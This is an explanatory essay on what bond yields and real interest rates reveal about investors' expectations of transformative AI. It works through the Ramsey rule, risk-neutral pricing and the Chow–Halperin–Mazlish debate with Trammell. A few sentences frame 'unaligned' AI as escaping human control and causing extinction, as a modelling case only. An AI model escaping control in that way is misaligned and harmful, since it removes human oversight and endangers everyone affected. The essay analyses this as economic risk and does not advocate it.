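# What Market Prices Say About AI Timelines and Whether Alignment Will Succeed

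## How a price can carry a belief about the future

Anyone who buys a bond or a share pays now for money that arrives later, so the price depends partly on what buyers expect to happen in between. Economists have long used such prices to infer what traders believe. Since 2023, several have tried to infer whether investors expect advanced AI soon and what they think it will do.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI capabilities keep rising with computing power for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He compared the consequences to those of the industrial revolution and thought that extremely rapid economic growth could follow, but allowed that AI systems acting on their own might, in extreme cases, threaten humanity. In September, he again raised both the hope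 of much faster growth and the risk of losing control in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Bond prices look less unusual. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), the economist Basil Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75% that morning, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He argued that the rate would be far higher if investors shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco who work on AI. Other economists doubt this.

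### Transformative AI and its two outcomes

Transformative AI is AI that changes human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition comes from the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, and it does not require AI to match every human ability. An economic model needs quantities, so *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) splits the idea into two cases. Aligned transformative AI acts as people intend and makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. Unaligned transformative AI escapes human control and causes human extinction.

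The 30% figure comes from the researcher Tom Davidson, who used it to mark growth roughly ten times faster than today's. At that pace, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with more than 23 years at 3%. Chow and colleagues treat the figure as a rough approximation.

These two cases are the ends of a wide range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets out scenarios from extinction to "post-scarcity", an economy of general abundance. Between those extremes, AI might raise growth to 8%, for example, or leave people alive but powerless. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers treated "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome, and the median respondent gave it a 10% chance if human-level AI arrives. The interest-rate models simplify by including only extinction, since it would make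 savings useless, while people who were merely disempowered might still have a use for them.

### Bonds, yields and the real interest rate

A bond is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. The simplest kind makes one payment, at the end. If a bond like this pays $100 in ten years and costs $61.39 today, a buyer who holds it to maturity earns 5% a year. This annual return is the bond's yield. If people become less keen to save and the price drops to $55.84, the next buyer earns 6%. The final payment does not change, so a lower price always means a higher yield.

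Most government bonds promise dollar payments that aren't adjusted for inflation. On 15 October 2026, the ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.10% and the 30-year bond 5.43% (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). These are nominal yields, and part of each only makes up for rising prices. The real interest rate is the nominal yield minus expected inflation. It matters here because savers give up goods and services now for goods and services later.

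Expected inflation is hard to take out because estimates of it differ. Chow and colleagues note that in September 2023, a crude statistical forecast would have carried forward the past year's 3.7% inflation, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Choosing one over the other changes the estimated real rate by one percentage point, which is a lot when real rates are as low as 2% or 3%.

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which the US government has sold since 1997, make the subtraction unnecessary. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains that the principal rises and falls with the consumer price index, while the interest rate stays at the level set at auction. If prices rise by 3%, a principal of $1,000 becomes $1,030, and the interest, a fixed percentage of the principal, also rises by 3%. The buyer has locked in a return in purchasing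 power, so the yield on TIPS measures the real interest rate directly.

Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) measure real interest rates almost directly. TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, and long ones carry a term premium, the extra yield investors demand for tying up their money. Chow and colleagues think these distortions are smaller than the errors from guessing at inflation.

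### The interest-rate rule

Beliefs about AI reach the real interest rate through people's willingness to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, the January 2023 post that argued from low rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, used a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a term of its own, it is

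r = ρ + h + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the extinction hazard (the probability per year that humanity dies out), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is the strength of consumption smoothing, people's wish to spread their spending over time.

Impatience raises the interest rate because people who prefer a pleasure now to the same pleasure next year will lend only if the borrower pays them to wait. A common value for this impatience, ρ, is 1% a year.

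The risk of extinction raises interest rates in much the same way, because savings are useless if nobody is alive to spend them. If that risk is 5% a year, lenders need to earn about five percentage points more interest if they survive for lending to be as attractive as spending.

The growth term is less obvious. People who expect to be much richer in ten years gain little from an extra dollar then and would rather have it now, while they are poorer, so they save less or try to borrow. But they can't all bring their spending forward at once, because every borrower needs a lender. The interest rate therefore rises until enough people are willing to hold the existing bonds. How far it rises depends on σ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if σ = 1, which economists call logarithmic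 utility, and cuts it to a quarter if σ = 2.

The three terms come out of one comparison. Write u′(C) for the value of a little more consumption to someone who already consumes C. Saving one unit today costs u′(C₀). It brings 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁), marked down for impatience and for the chance that nobody survives. The rate settles where cost and benefit are equal:

u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) × (1 − h) × (1 + r) × u′(C₁)

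If u′(C) = C^(−σ) and consumption grows at rate g, taking logarithms of both sides gives a close approximation to the rule when the numbers are small.

With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and no hazard, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues collected never went above 5%. Economists disagree about σ, and the estimates in the later paper imply a range of 0.5 to 5, but even at 0.5, 30% growth implies a rate of about 16%. If growth stayed at 2%, the yearly hazard would have to be about 28% to raise the rate from 3% to 31%.

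The rule assumes that people know what g will be. If they are unsure, they save more in case growth is low, and this precautionary saving lowers the rate by σ²/2 times the variance of growth. In ordinary times the correction is tiny. With σ = 1 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, it is 0.02 points. Beliefs about growth with AI could be far more spread out. A standard deviation of 20 points would lower the rate by two points if σ is 1, or by eight if σ is 2.

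### Prices across possible futures

The stochastic discount factor, usually written M, handles uncertainty in a more general way. It is what a unit of consumption in a given future state is worth today. The price of any asset is then the average of M times the asset's payoff, over all possible states, with each state weighted by its probability:

price = E[M × payoff]

M is high in states where people are poor, because an extra unit is worth more to them, and low in states where they are rich. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, observe that M could fall to zero in two of the futures people discuss for AI. After extinction, nobody can use a payment. In a post-scarcity economy, everyone already has all they want, so a payment adds nothing.

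A riskless bond that pays one unit in n years therefore costs E[M], and its yield is E[M]^(−1/n) − 1. When investors start to expect a lower M, whatever the cause, the bond's price falls and its yield rises. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because the price of a riskless bond depends only on E[M]. A share price can move because M has changed or because investors expect different profits, and the price alone is not enough to tell which happened.

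Because M differs between futures, a price can differ a lot from the belief behind it. Suppose investors think two futures are equally likely: a boom that doubles consumption and a standstill that leaves it unchanged. They have logarithmic utility and, to keep the arithmetic simple, value future utility as much as present utility. M is then 1/2 in the boom and 1 in the standstill.

| Claim that pays $1 in | Believed probability | M | Price today | Share of the riskless price |
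|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boom only | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.25 | 1/3 |
| the standstill only | 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 | 2/3 |
| both (riskless) | 1 | – | $0.75 | 1 |

The claim on the boom costs one third as much as the riskless claim. That third is the boom's risk-neutral probability, which is the probability an observer would infer from the price by ignoring that money is worth more in some states than in others. Investors actually believe the boom has an even chance. The prices imply odds of one to two, but a dollar is worth half as much in the boom, so the observer can recover the investors' belief by doubling the first number, which gives even odds.

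The error grows with the size of the boom. If consumption rose tenfold instead of doubling, the claim on the boom would cost one eleventh as much as the riskless claim, even though investors still believed the boom had an even chance of happening. An observer who read the price as a probability would put that chance at 9%.

### From the price back to the belief

Undoing the weighting works only if investors have formed a view about AI and traded on it. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using it. The reasoning is that a trader who thinks long-term bonds are too expensive will keep selling them until the price no longer looks wrong to her. The hypothesis does not require prices to be correct. Chow and colleagues, who defend the hypothesis, grant that the current price of anything is "almost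 certainly wrong", but they deny that anyone can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. Market prices have occasionally reflected facts before the public knew them, which is evidence for the hypothesis.

Nobody can test market efficiency in isolation, however, because calling a price wrong requires a model of the right price. Every test of the market is therefore also a test of the model. Chow and colleagues credit this idea, known as the joint-hypothesis problem, to the economist Eugene Fama. Suppose the rule linking expected growth to interest rates predicts a real rate of 31% for investors who expect explosive growth, and the actual rate is 3%. Investors may not expect explosive growth. They may also have paid no attention to AI, in which case efficiency has failed. Or the rule may be a poor account of who sets bond prices and why. This last explanation is plausible. Marginal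 Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes the abstract for a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the riskless rate falls to near zero.

High yields are also hard to interpret. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reported that by August 2026 measures of inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest levels in more than a decade. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thought that rising long-term yields might reflect an expected productivity boom from AI, Yasmin (2026) reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) attributed the rise in US yields to the risk from growing public debt. A higher yield is consistent with either explanation, so choosing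 between them requires other evidence.

Even with an attentive market and a sound model, it is hard to separate beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive, how much it will raise growth, and whether people will survive and benefit. Comparing maturities gives some evidence about the date, because a bond that pays out before anything changes should yield little extra. A rise in 30-year real rates with no change in ten-year rates would therefore point to a later arrival. Growth and survival are harder to distinguish because the rule adds the growth term, σg, to the risk to survival, h. With σ at 1, a real rate five points higher could mean five points of extra growth or a 5% yearly chance of extinction.

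Even if humanity survives, the benefits may not be widely shared. The g in the rule is an average, and Amodei worries about an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", in which output soars but many people are no better off.

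## The case that bond markets do not expect transformative AI soon

At the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which meant that buyers who held it to maturity would lose about 70% of their purchasing power. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used figures like these in a January 2023 post to argue that yields would be far higher if investors expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, before the bonds matured.

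### The simple version

If impatience is 1% a year and σ is 1, the interest-rate rule implies a real rate of 31% when growth is 30%. The actual rate was 1.6%. Subtracting impatience leaves 0.6 percentage points for growth and extinction risk combined.

Chow and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the gap. Investors may think transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, in which case people with shorter timelines (earlier expected dates of arrival) should ask why investors with so much money at stake disagree with them. Or investors may be wrong, in which case anyone who sees the mistake could profit by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues thought the first explanation more likely.

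The argument needs few assumptions. It holds whether or not alignment succeeds, because expecting either rapid growth or extinction would raise real interest rates. Share prices are a less clear signal, since extinction would make shares worthless. The speed of the change doesn't matter, provided that people are much richer, or dead, before the bond matures. Very unequal gains would weaken the effect, but according to the post, the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices. If they expect to become far wealthier, they will save less, and rates will rise even if everyone else expects no gains.

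The argument does need investors to be good forecasters. The post gives two stock market examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices apparently pointed to the responsible firm before any official finding. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while those of firms producing other radioactive metals stayed flat, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. In both cases, however, somebody already knew the answer and could trade on it, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. The post also listed tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

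### Adding uncertainty about the date

Few people are certain that growth will reach 30%, so the post also works out what the 30-year rate should be if transformative AI might arrive in any year or not at all. The yearly chances come from a smoothed version of a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who compares trends in computing power with estimates of the computation done by the human brain. The chance of arrival is 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. These figures are slightly cautious, since they reach a cumulative 50% only around 2045, while Cotra's own median was 2040.

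Until AI arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned and humanity dies out, and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The 15% was the median estimate of the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Impatience is again 1%, and σ is 1.

A riskless bond is worth the average of the stochastic discount factor over all these futures. For a bond that pays one unit in 30 years, that average is approximately

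price = e^(−30ρ) × [S × 1.018^(−30) + 0.85 × Σ pₜ × 1.018^(−t) × 1.3^(−(30−t))]

where S is the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived after 30 years, and pₜ is the chance that it arrives after t years. Extinction adds nothing to the sum.

The yearly chances make S about 37%, and in those futures the bond keeps its ordinary value. It loses most of that value in the boom futures. For example, if AI arrives ten years before the bond matures, consumption grows almost fourteenfold in that decade instead of by a fifth, so the payment is worth less than a tenth of what it would have been. The boom futures together add only about 5% of the bond's ordinary value, so the bond is worth about 42% of its price in a world without transformative AI. A bond paying $100 in 30 years would cost about $18 instead of $44.

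That loss comes to about three percentage points a year when spread over 30 years. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI has no chance of arriving. The assumed chance of misalignment hardly affects the result, because the bond is worth little in a boom and nothing after extinction.

The date matters much more. The paper scales down Cotra's probabilities, then tries two much shorter timelines with a constant yearly chance (about 13% for the shortest).

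| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

People save more as a precaution when bad times are possible, which reduces these numbers. Even with an added 20% chance that the economy would stop growing at some point before 2053, Cotra's timeline raised the rate by 2.1 points.

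### Why the difference matters more than the level

Even without AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, well above the 1.6% that investors could actually get. Simple models of this kind usually predict rates that are too high, partly because they leave out precautionary saving. Comparing the 5.9% it predicts with AI to the actual 1.6% would therefore count this error as an effect of AI. If the model overshoots by the same amount with and without AI, subtracting 2.8% from 5.9% cancels the error and leaves a difference of about three points.

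The November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose people face risks to their own incomes that they cannot insure against, such as losing a job. They save more, and in a simple model of such an economy the rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − γ

where γ measures the extra saving. The new term lowers the rate at every level of growth, but an extra point of growth still raises it by σ. A model with overlapping generations of workers and retirees also changes the level and keeps the slope. The cancellation fails, though, if AI changes γ itself, for instance by making people more afraid of losing their jobs.

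The differences also show which beliefs the 2022 evidence could rule out. If investors had already priced in Cotra's timeline, the 30-year rate without AI would have been about −1.5%. That would be strange for the United States, but British investors had accepted −2.4% a year earlier. A 50% chance within ten years would imply a rate without AI of −4.9%, and a 50% chance within five years would imply −11.4%, neither of which is plausible under any theory of ordinary saving.

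The argument is therefore strong against very short timelines and much weaker against moderate ones. US 30-year real rates rose by two percentage points in 2022 alone, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If AI raised rates by half a point or one point, the increase would be hard to find among movements of that size.

Halperin later described the argument in similar terms. In the March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, he said that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates, and that the evidence mainly rules out the most extreme growth in the near term. In *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview, the economists Benzell and Fradkin pressed him on how much a higher rate would change his own forecast. He declined to turn rates into probabilities and called the argument a "sanity check".

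He combines the evidence from bonds with other evidence about AI rather than simply adopting the view he attributes to investors. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he gave a 10% or 15% chance to things "getting really crazy before 2030" and a 50% to 80% chance to transformative AI arriving between 2035 and 2050. Those beliefs are close to Cotra's, and in the 2023 model they would add roughly three percentage points to the 30-year rate. Yet he thought the rise in rates since 2021 had little to do with AI.

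### From the first post to the 2026 version

When Chow and colleagues turned the post into a paper in November 2023, they put less weight on the calibrated forecast and more on theory and data. They checked whether the link between growth and interest rates holds in several types of economic model, added survey forecasts from 89 countries and discussed share, land and commodity prices. In December 2024, they gave the paper a narrower title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

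According to Andrews and Farboodi, the newest version (June 2026) shows that medium-term real rates tend to be higher in countries and periods where people expect faster growth, and also where faster growth follows. Its appendix lists models in which rates could stay flat or fall even when people expect faster growth. In one, people care only about how much they consume compared with others. In another, new goods keep extra spending valuable however rich people become.

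Neither exception affects the claim about extinction, and the central argument has not changed since 2023. The paper was still a working paper in August 2026, when *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) cited it. That study reported that AI news did not explain the rise of about one percentage point in the natural rate since 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed.

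### Whether expected growth raises real rates

Testing whether real rates are higher when people expect faster growth is difficult, because nobody observes expectations directly and inflation-linked bonds are fairly new.

The post's main test uses inflation-linked bonds from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Chow and colleagues compared the real yield at the end of each year with economic growth over the next 10 years for all four countries, and over the next 15 and 20 years where the data allowed. Higher yields were followed by faster growth. From the ten-year real yields of late 2022, the fitted line predicted growth over the next decade of 2.6% a year for the United States, where the yield was 1.6%, and 0.7% for the United Kingdom, where it was −0.2%. An extra percentage point of real yield thus went with about one extra point of annual growth.

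The pattern linking real yields to later growth rests on little independent evidence. US data on these yields begin in 1999, and by 2022 only the yields from 1999 to 2012 had a full decade of growth to compare them with. Decades that start a year apart share nine years of growth, and the four economies tend to rise and fall together. Growth and real rates also both declined over the period as populations aged and other slow changes took place, so one need not have caused the other. The paper acknowledges these problems and includes no formal tests of the pattern.

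They also compared ten-year bond yields with later output growth in 39 countries since 1954, adjusting neither for inflation. The link was again positive, but they considered this weaker evidence because changes in inflation could swamp changes in real growth.

The 2023 paper comes closer to testing expectations directly. Chow and colleagues used about 30 years of surveys from 89 countries, in which the firm Consensus Economics asked professional forecasters what growth and inflation they expected over the next ten years. They estimated real rates by subtracting the inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, and also used inflation-linked bonds where these existed. They then estimated how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. The ranges below cover expected growth in both consumption and GDP.

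| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Every estimate is positive, and nearly all are statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper gives more weight to the comparisons of changes than to those of levels, because a constant error in a country's measured rate drops out of the change. The estimates from changes average 0.53. If that held for growth rising from 2% to 30%, the real rate would rise by about 15 percentage points. Even the lowest estimate, 0.19, would imply a rise of more than five points.

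The paper's main estimates describe how bond yields respond to small revisions in expected GDP growth. To limit the influence of outliers, the paper excludes observations in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. It reports that the signs of the results do not depend on this exclusion. Explosive growth would be a revision of 28 points, so applying the estimates to it requires a large extrapolation.

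Expected growth also explains only between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real interest rates. This makes it hard to infer a change in expected growth from a modest change in rates, but it does not refute the theory, because many other things move rates too.

Default risk is another difficulty, because some governments in the sample might not repay and their bonds yield more as a result. The authors estimated the yearly probability of default from the price of credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts on government debt, assuming that bondholders would recover 60% after a default. They then subtracted that probability from the yield. If insurance costs 1% a year, this removes about 2.5 percentage points, although bondholders expect to lose only about one, because they would get most of their money back after a default. The results pointed in the same direction when the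 authors subtracted the price of the insurance instead.

None of these comparisons shows that growth expectations cause rates to change, because something else, such as a financial crisis, could move both. The introduction to the 2023 paper announces a better test, based on news about valuable patents. A patent can raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to the bond market, so a rise in real rates after such news would be good evidence that growth expectations affect rates. The section meant for the results states that news of patents raises both later growth and real interest rates, but it gives no estimates, only a note that the work is "In progress". The December 2024 abstract says that growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher rates, but it bases this on the cross-country data.

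### Studies that found a weak or negative link

Several earlier studies instead found that real interest rates had only a modest link with growth, or a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi list work by James Hamilton and co-authors (2016), Claudio Borio and co-authors (2017), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), and Kenneth Rogoff and co-authors (2024). Some of these studies cover far more history than inflation-linked bonds can. The 2024 study, for example, followed long-term real rates from 1311 to 2022.

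Chow and colleagues reply that much of this literature measures real rates badly. Lunsford and West, and Borio and his co-authors, estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which gives wrong estimates when inflation is about to change direction. Old government bonds also carried a serious risk of default. Paul Schmelzing, a co-author of the Rogoff study, had earlier estimated that real rates rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, but Chow and colleagues suspect that the increase reflected lenders' fear of default.

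The link between growth and real rates also depends on the length of the loan. When a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, the economy slows, so high real rates go with low growth for a year or two. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and higher expected growth should raise real rates. A study of short-term rates may therefore find a negative link even if the theory is right about 30-year bonds. This could explain the result of Hamilton and his co-authors, who studied the rate on overnight loans between banks, but it cannot explain the result of Rogoff and his co-authors, who studied long-term rates.

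Poor measurement can explain a negative link between interest rates and growth only if measured rates are too high when growth is low. Random errors in the measured rate would make a positive link harder to see, but they would not turn it negative. Default risk does raise measured rates when growth is low. In the post's data, Greece's economy was shrinking while its bond yields were high because lenders feared it would not repay. Wars can have the same effect.

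The reply is therefore reasonable but does not settle the matter. Inflation-linked bonds measure real rates well over a few decades in a few rich countries, while the older studies measure them badly over a much longer and more varied period. When Chow and colleagues moved to a wider sample and ordinary bonds, their estimate for levels fell from more than 0.6 to 0.19. They attribute part of the drop to worse data from emerging markets, but the link may also be weaker outside the countries that issue inflation-linked bonds.

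### Whether expected death lowers saving

There is much less evidence about extinction risk. Chow and colleagues found almost none on how real rates respond to it, and nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed over time. The researchers instead used evidence about people who learned that they would probably live longer, or die sooner, than they had thought.

Two of the studies come from Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler compared places that got a new AIDS treatment earlier with places that got it later. People saved more and spent more on education where the treatment had arrived and they could expect to live longer. Alberto Ciancio and co-authors ran an experiment with people who underestimated their chances of survival. Those who received accurate information invested more in farming and livestock.

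Evidence from Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that lowers life expectancy to about 60, points in the other direction. Emily Oster and co-authors found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A degree takes money and time up front and brings returns over decades, much like a long-term bond, so it makes sense that people who expect shorter lives are less willing to pursue one.

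These studies support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner save less. They do not show that interest rates would rise, because a few people saving less in one region will not move a national bond market. The expectation of extinction could also reduce saving more than the expectation of ordinary death does. A parent who expects to die may save more for her children, but she has no such reason if they would die too.

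The Cold War may be a case of whole populations fearing death together, but Chow and colleagues describe the evidence on saving inconsistently. Their post says that people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. Their 2023 paper says that people who thought so saved more in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, and that US saving rose with public fear of nuclear war during the Cold War. But it also says that across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, more fear went with less saving. The paper presents all these results as support for the theory, so the reversal may be a mistake.

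Nuclear war would be a poor stand-in for extinction even if the results agreed. Many people might survive it in a ruined economy, where they would badly need any savings that kept their value. Fear of such a disaster can make people save more, which lowers interest rates. The interest-rate argument applies only to a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

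## The case that interest rates cannot rule out a belief in transformative AI

In a comment under the January 2023 post, the economist Philip Trammell objected that real interest rates alone put no upper bound below 100% on the probability investors give to explosive growth in the near term. Low rates fit the belief that nothing dramatic will happen. They also fit the belief that growth could be very fast or very slow, or that growth will be fast but extra money will stay useful because AI will create so many new things to buy. To infer disbelief from low rates, an economist has to rule out these alternatives first, and Trammell thought the post had ruled out only part of one.

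### A small chance of being poor

The objection depends on an asymmetry in the stochastic discount factor. The value of an extra dollar to people cannot fall below zero however rich they become, but it rises without limit as they get poorer. A bond's price averages this value over all possible futures, so a few very bad futures can outweigh many good ones.

A simple example is a bond that pays one unit in 30 years, with σ set to 1 and impatience left out, which would add the same amount to every rate below. The payment is then worth today one divided by the factor by which consumption has grown by then. If consumption is certain to grow by 2% a year, it multiplies by 1.81, and the bond costs 1/1.81 = 0.552.

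Now suppose investors see an even chance that consumption will instead rise fifty-fold, which is roughly what happens if 30% growth begins after 16 ordinary years. The price falls to

0.5 × 1/50 + 0.5 × 0.552 = 0.286

and the interest rate rises by

ln(0.552 / 0.286) / 30 = 2.2 percentage points a year.

Next, take five points of probability from the ordinary case and give them to a future in which consumption falls to one fifth of today's level. A unit is worth five times as much there as it is now, so the price becomes

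0.5 × 1/50 + 0.45 × 0.552 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.508

and the addition to the rate shrinks to 0.3 points. The 5% chance of poverty contributes 0.25 to the price, and the 50% chance of a boom contributes 0.01. At a 6% chance of poverty, the boom would leave no trace in the rate at all.

| Fifty-fold boom | Ordinary 2% growth | No growth | Fall to one fifth | Bond price | Addition to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
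| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.552 | – |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.286 | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0% | 0.308 | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 45% | 0% | 5% | 0.508 | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.510 | 0.3 points |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.518 | 0.2 points |

The last row supports Trammell's claim about upper bounds. Investors who are 90% sure of a boom would accept almost the same real rate as investors who are sure nothing will change, if the outcome in the other 10% is bad enough. Even a 99% chance of a boom would raise the real rate by only 0.2 percentage points if the remaining 1% meant living on one fiftieth of today's consumption. Interest rates can therefore put an upper bound on the probability investors assign to a boom only if we assume a limit on how poor they think they might become.

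Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had added a chance of stagnation, which reduced the rise in rates from about three percentage points to 2.1. Trammell said this was enough to "mostly offset" the effect of AI, which overstates it, since about two thirds of the rise remains. His better point was that their post included no futures in which consumption shrinks, a worse outcome than stagnation.

One of the authors conceded in reply that the level of rates was consistent with some chance of transformative AI alongside a possibly smaller chance of "a second dark age". He thought a dark age unlikely, since returns to innovation would have to diminish extremely fast or birth rates would have to fall faster than anyone expects. The philosopher William MacAskill gives stagnation a 35% chance in *What We Owe the Future*, though he means civilization's long-run course, not the next 30 years. The forecasting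 group Samotsvety put it at 5%. In the example above, a 5% chance of stagnation lowers the addition from 2.2 points to 1.9, and a 35% chance lowers it to 0.7. The authors are right that stagnation has to be quite likely before it matters, but their reply does not work against collapse, because even a few percent chance of collapse is enough to matter.

In the collapse case, the example assumes that a government whose citizens have lost four fifths of their consumption will still repay its debts in full, adjusted for inflation. If it paid nothing in those futures, the yield would be 2.5 points above the ordinary case instead of 0.3. Investors who fear economic collapse therefore have less reason to want Treasury bonds than the example implies.

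A wide spread of outcomes can hold rates down without such an extreme case. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter consider long-term growth that averages about 7% a year but is substantially risky. They give risk aversion and consumption smoothing separate values, whereas the simple rule uses σ for both. With smoothing at 1, a guaranteed rise in growth from 2% to 7% would add five points to the real rate. In their model, with risky growth, the riskless rate rises by about half a point, and the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises by about three. Trammell had suggested looking for this pattern, because the premium should widen if investors hold bonds as insurance against a bad outcome. He thought it had widened, though weakly.

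### Disasters that leave survivors

AI could go wrong without killing everyone, and for interest rates the difference is large. Suppose that each year there is a probability h of extinction and a probability p that consumption falls to a fraction c of its earlier level. With σ at 1, the two dangers together change the real rate by approximately

h − p × (1/c − 1)

A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate an investor asks for by one percentage point, while a 1% yearly chance of consumption falling to one fifth of its current level lowers it by four, because savings are worth more to people who have become poor. An investor who expected a 4% yearly chance of extinction and a 1% yearly chance of such a collapse would therefore ask for the same rate as one who expected neither. If those odds held for 30 years, humanity would have a 71% chance of going extinct, but the 30-year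 interest rate would be unchanged.

Chow and colleagues grant that disasters with survivors may lower real rates, but this weakens their argument more than their post allows. Their claim that rates would rise if investors expected unaligned AI holds only for investors who expect extinction and nothing short of it, and people worried about AI usually fear a mixture. For example, the survey of machine-learning researchers put extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, and a price that responds to the two in opposite directions cannot measure their combined probability. The risk of default again helps the original argument, since a government may not survive the kind of disaster that would make its bonds valuable.

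### Gains that bond buyers do not share

Trammell pointed out that investors care about their own future consumption, not GDP. They might be certain that AI will accelerate growth and still worry that it will make a few people rich and themselves poor. That worry gives them no reason to doubt that their loans will be repaid.

The last row of the table can also describe this worry. Suppose the economy as a whole is certain to boom, but only nine people in ten become fifty times richer, while the tenth falls to one fifth of today's consumption. If nobody can predict who will lose or insure against it, each investor faces the odds in that row, and the real rate rises by 0.2 points. The government would still have no trouble paying its debts.

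Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection, and one of their two answers was that growth above 30% "would not be possible without having economy-wide benefits". Trammell was not convinced, and reasoned that some investors presumably weren't either. Even if the claim is true, it does not answer the objection. In the example, 90% of people share in the boom, but rates stay low because everyone fears being left out. That fear does not require the gains to go to a small elite. A more relevant answer would be that such a rich society would look after the losers, since even modest transfers would remove the worst outcomes, which account for nearly all of the effect on rates.

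Their other answer was that prices weight investors by wealth, so the wishes of the future rich should dominate. This holds if everyone has the same σ, knows what they will earn and can borrow against it. The future winners will then borrow from the future losers, and the rate will rise until the winners no longer want to borrow more. Each person's consumption ends up growing at the same pace as the total, so the rate depends only on total growth, not on who gets the gains. Inequality therefore breaks the interest-rate rule only if something also keeps the winners from borrowing, such as limits on credit or gains too uncertain to risk spending in advance.

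In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, which has both inequality and limited access to markets, the equity premium expands from 6% to more than 20% as the riskless rate drops to near zero, according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution. The effect on yields is negative but muted at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism as a shift of wealth toward people who invest in risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and live mainly on wages, so if AI makes their work less valuable, their consumption can fall while total consumption rises. Maresca describes workers who save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

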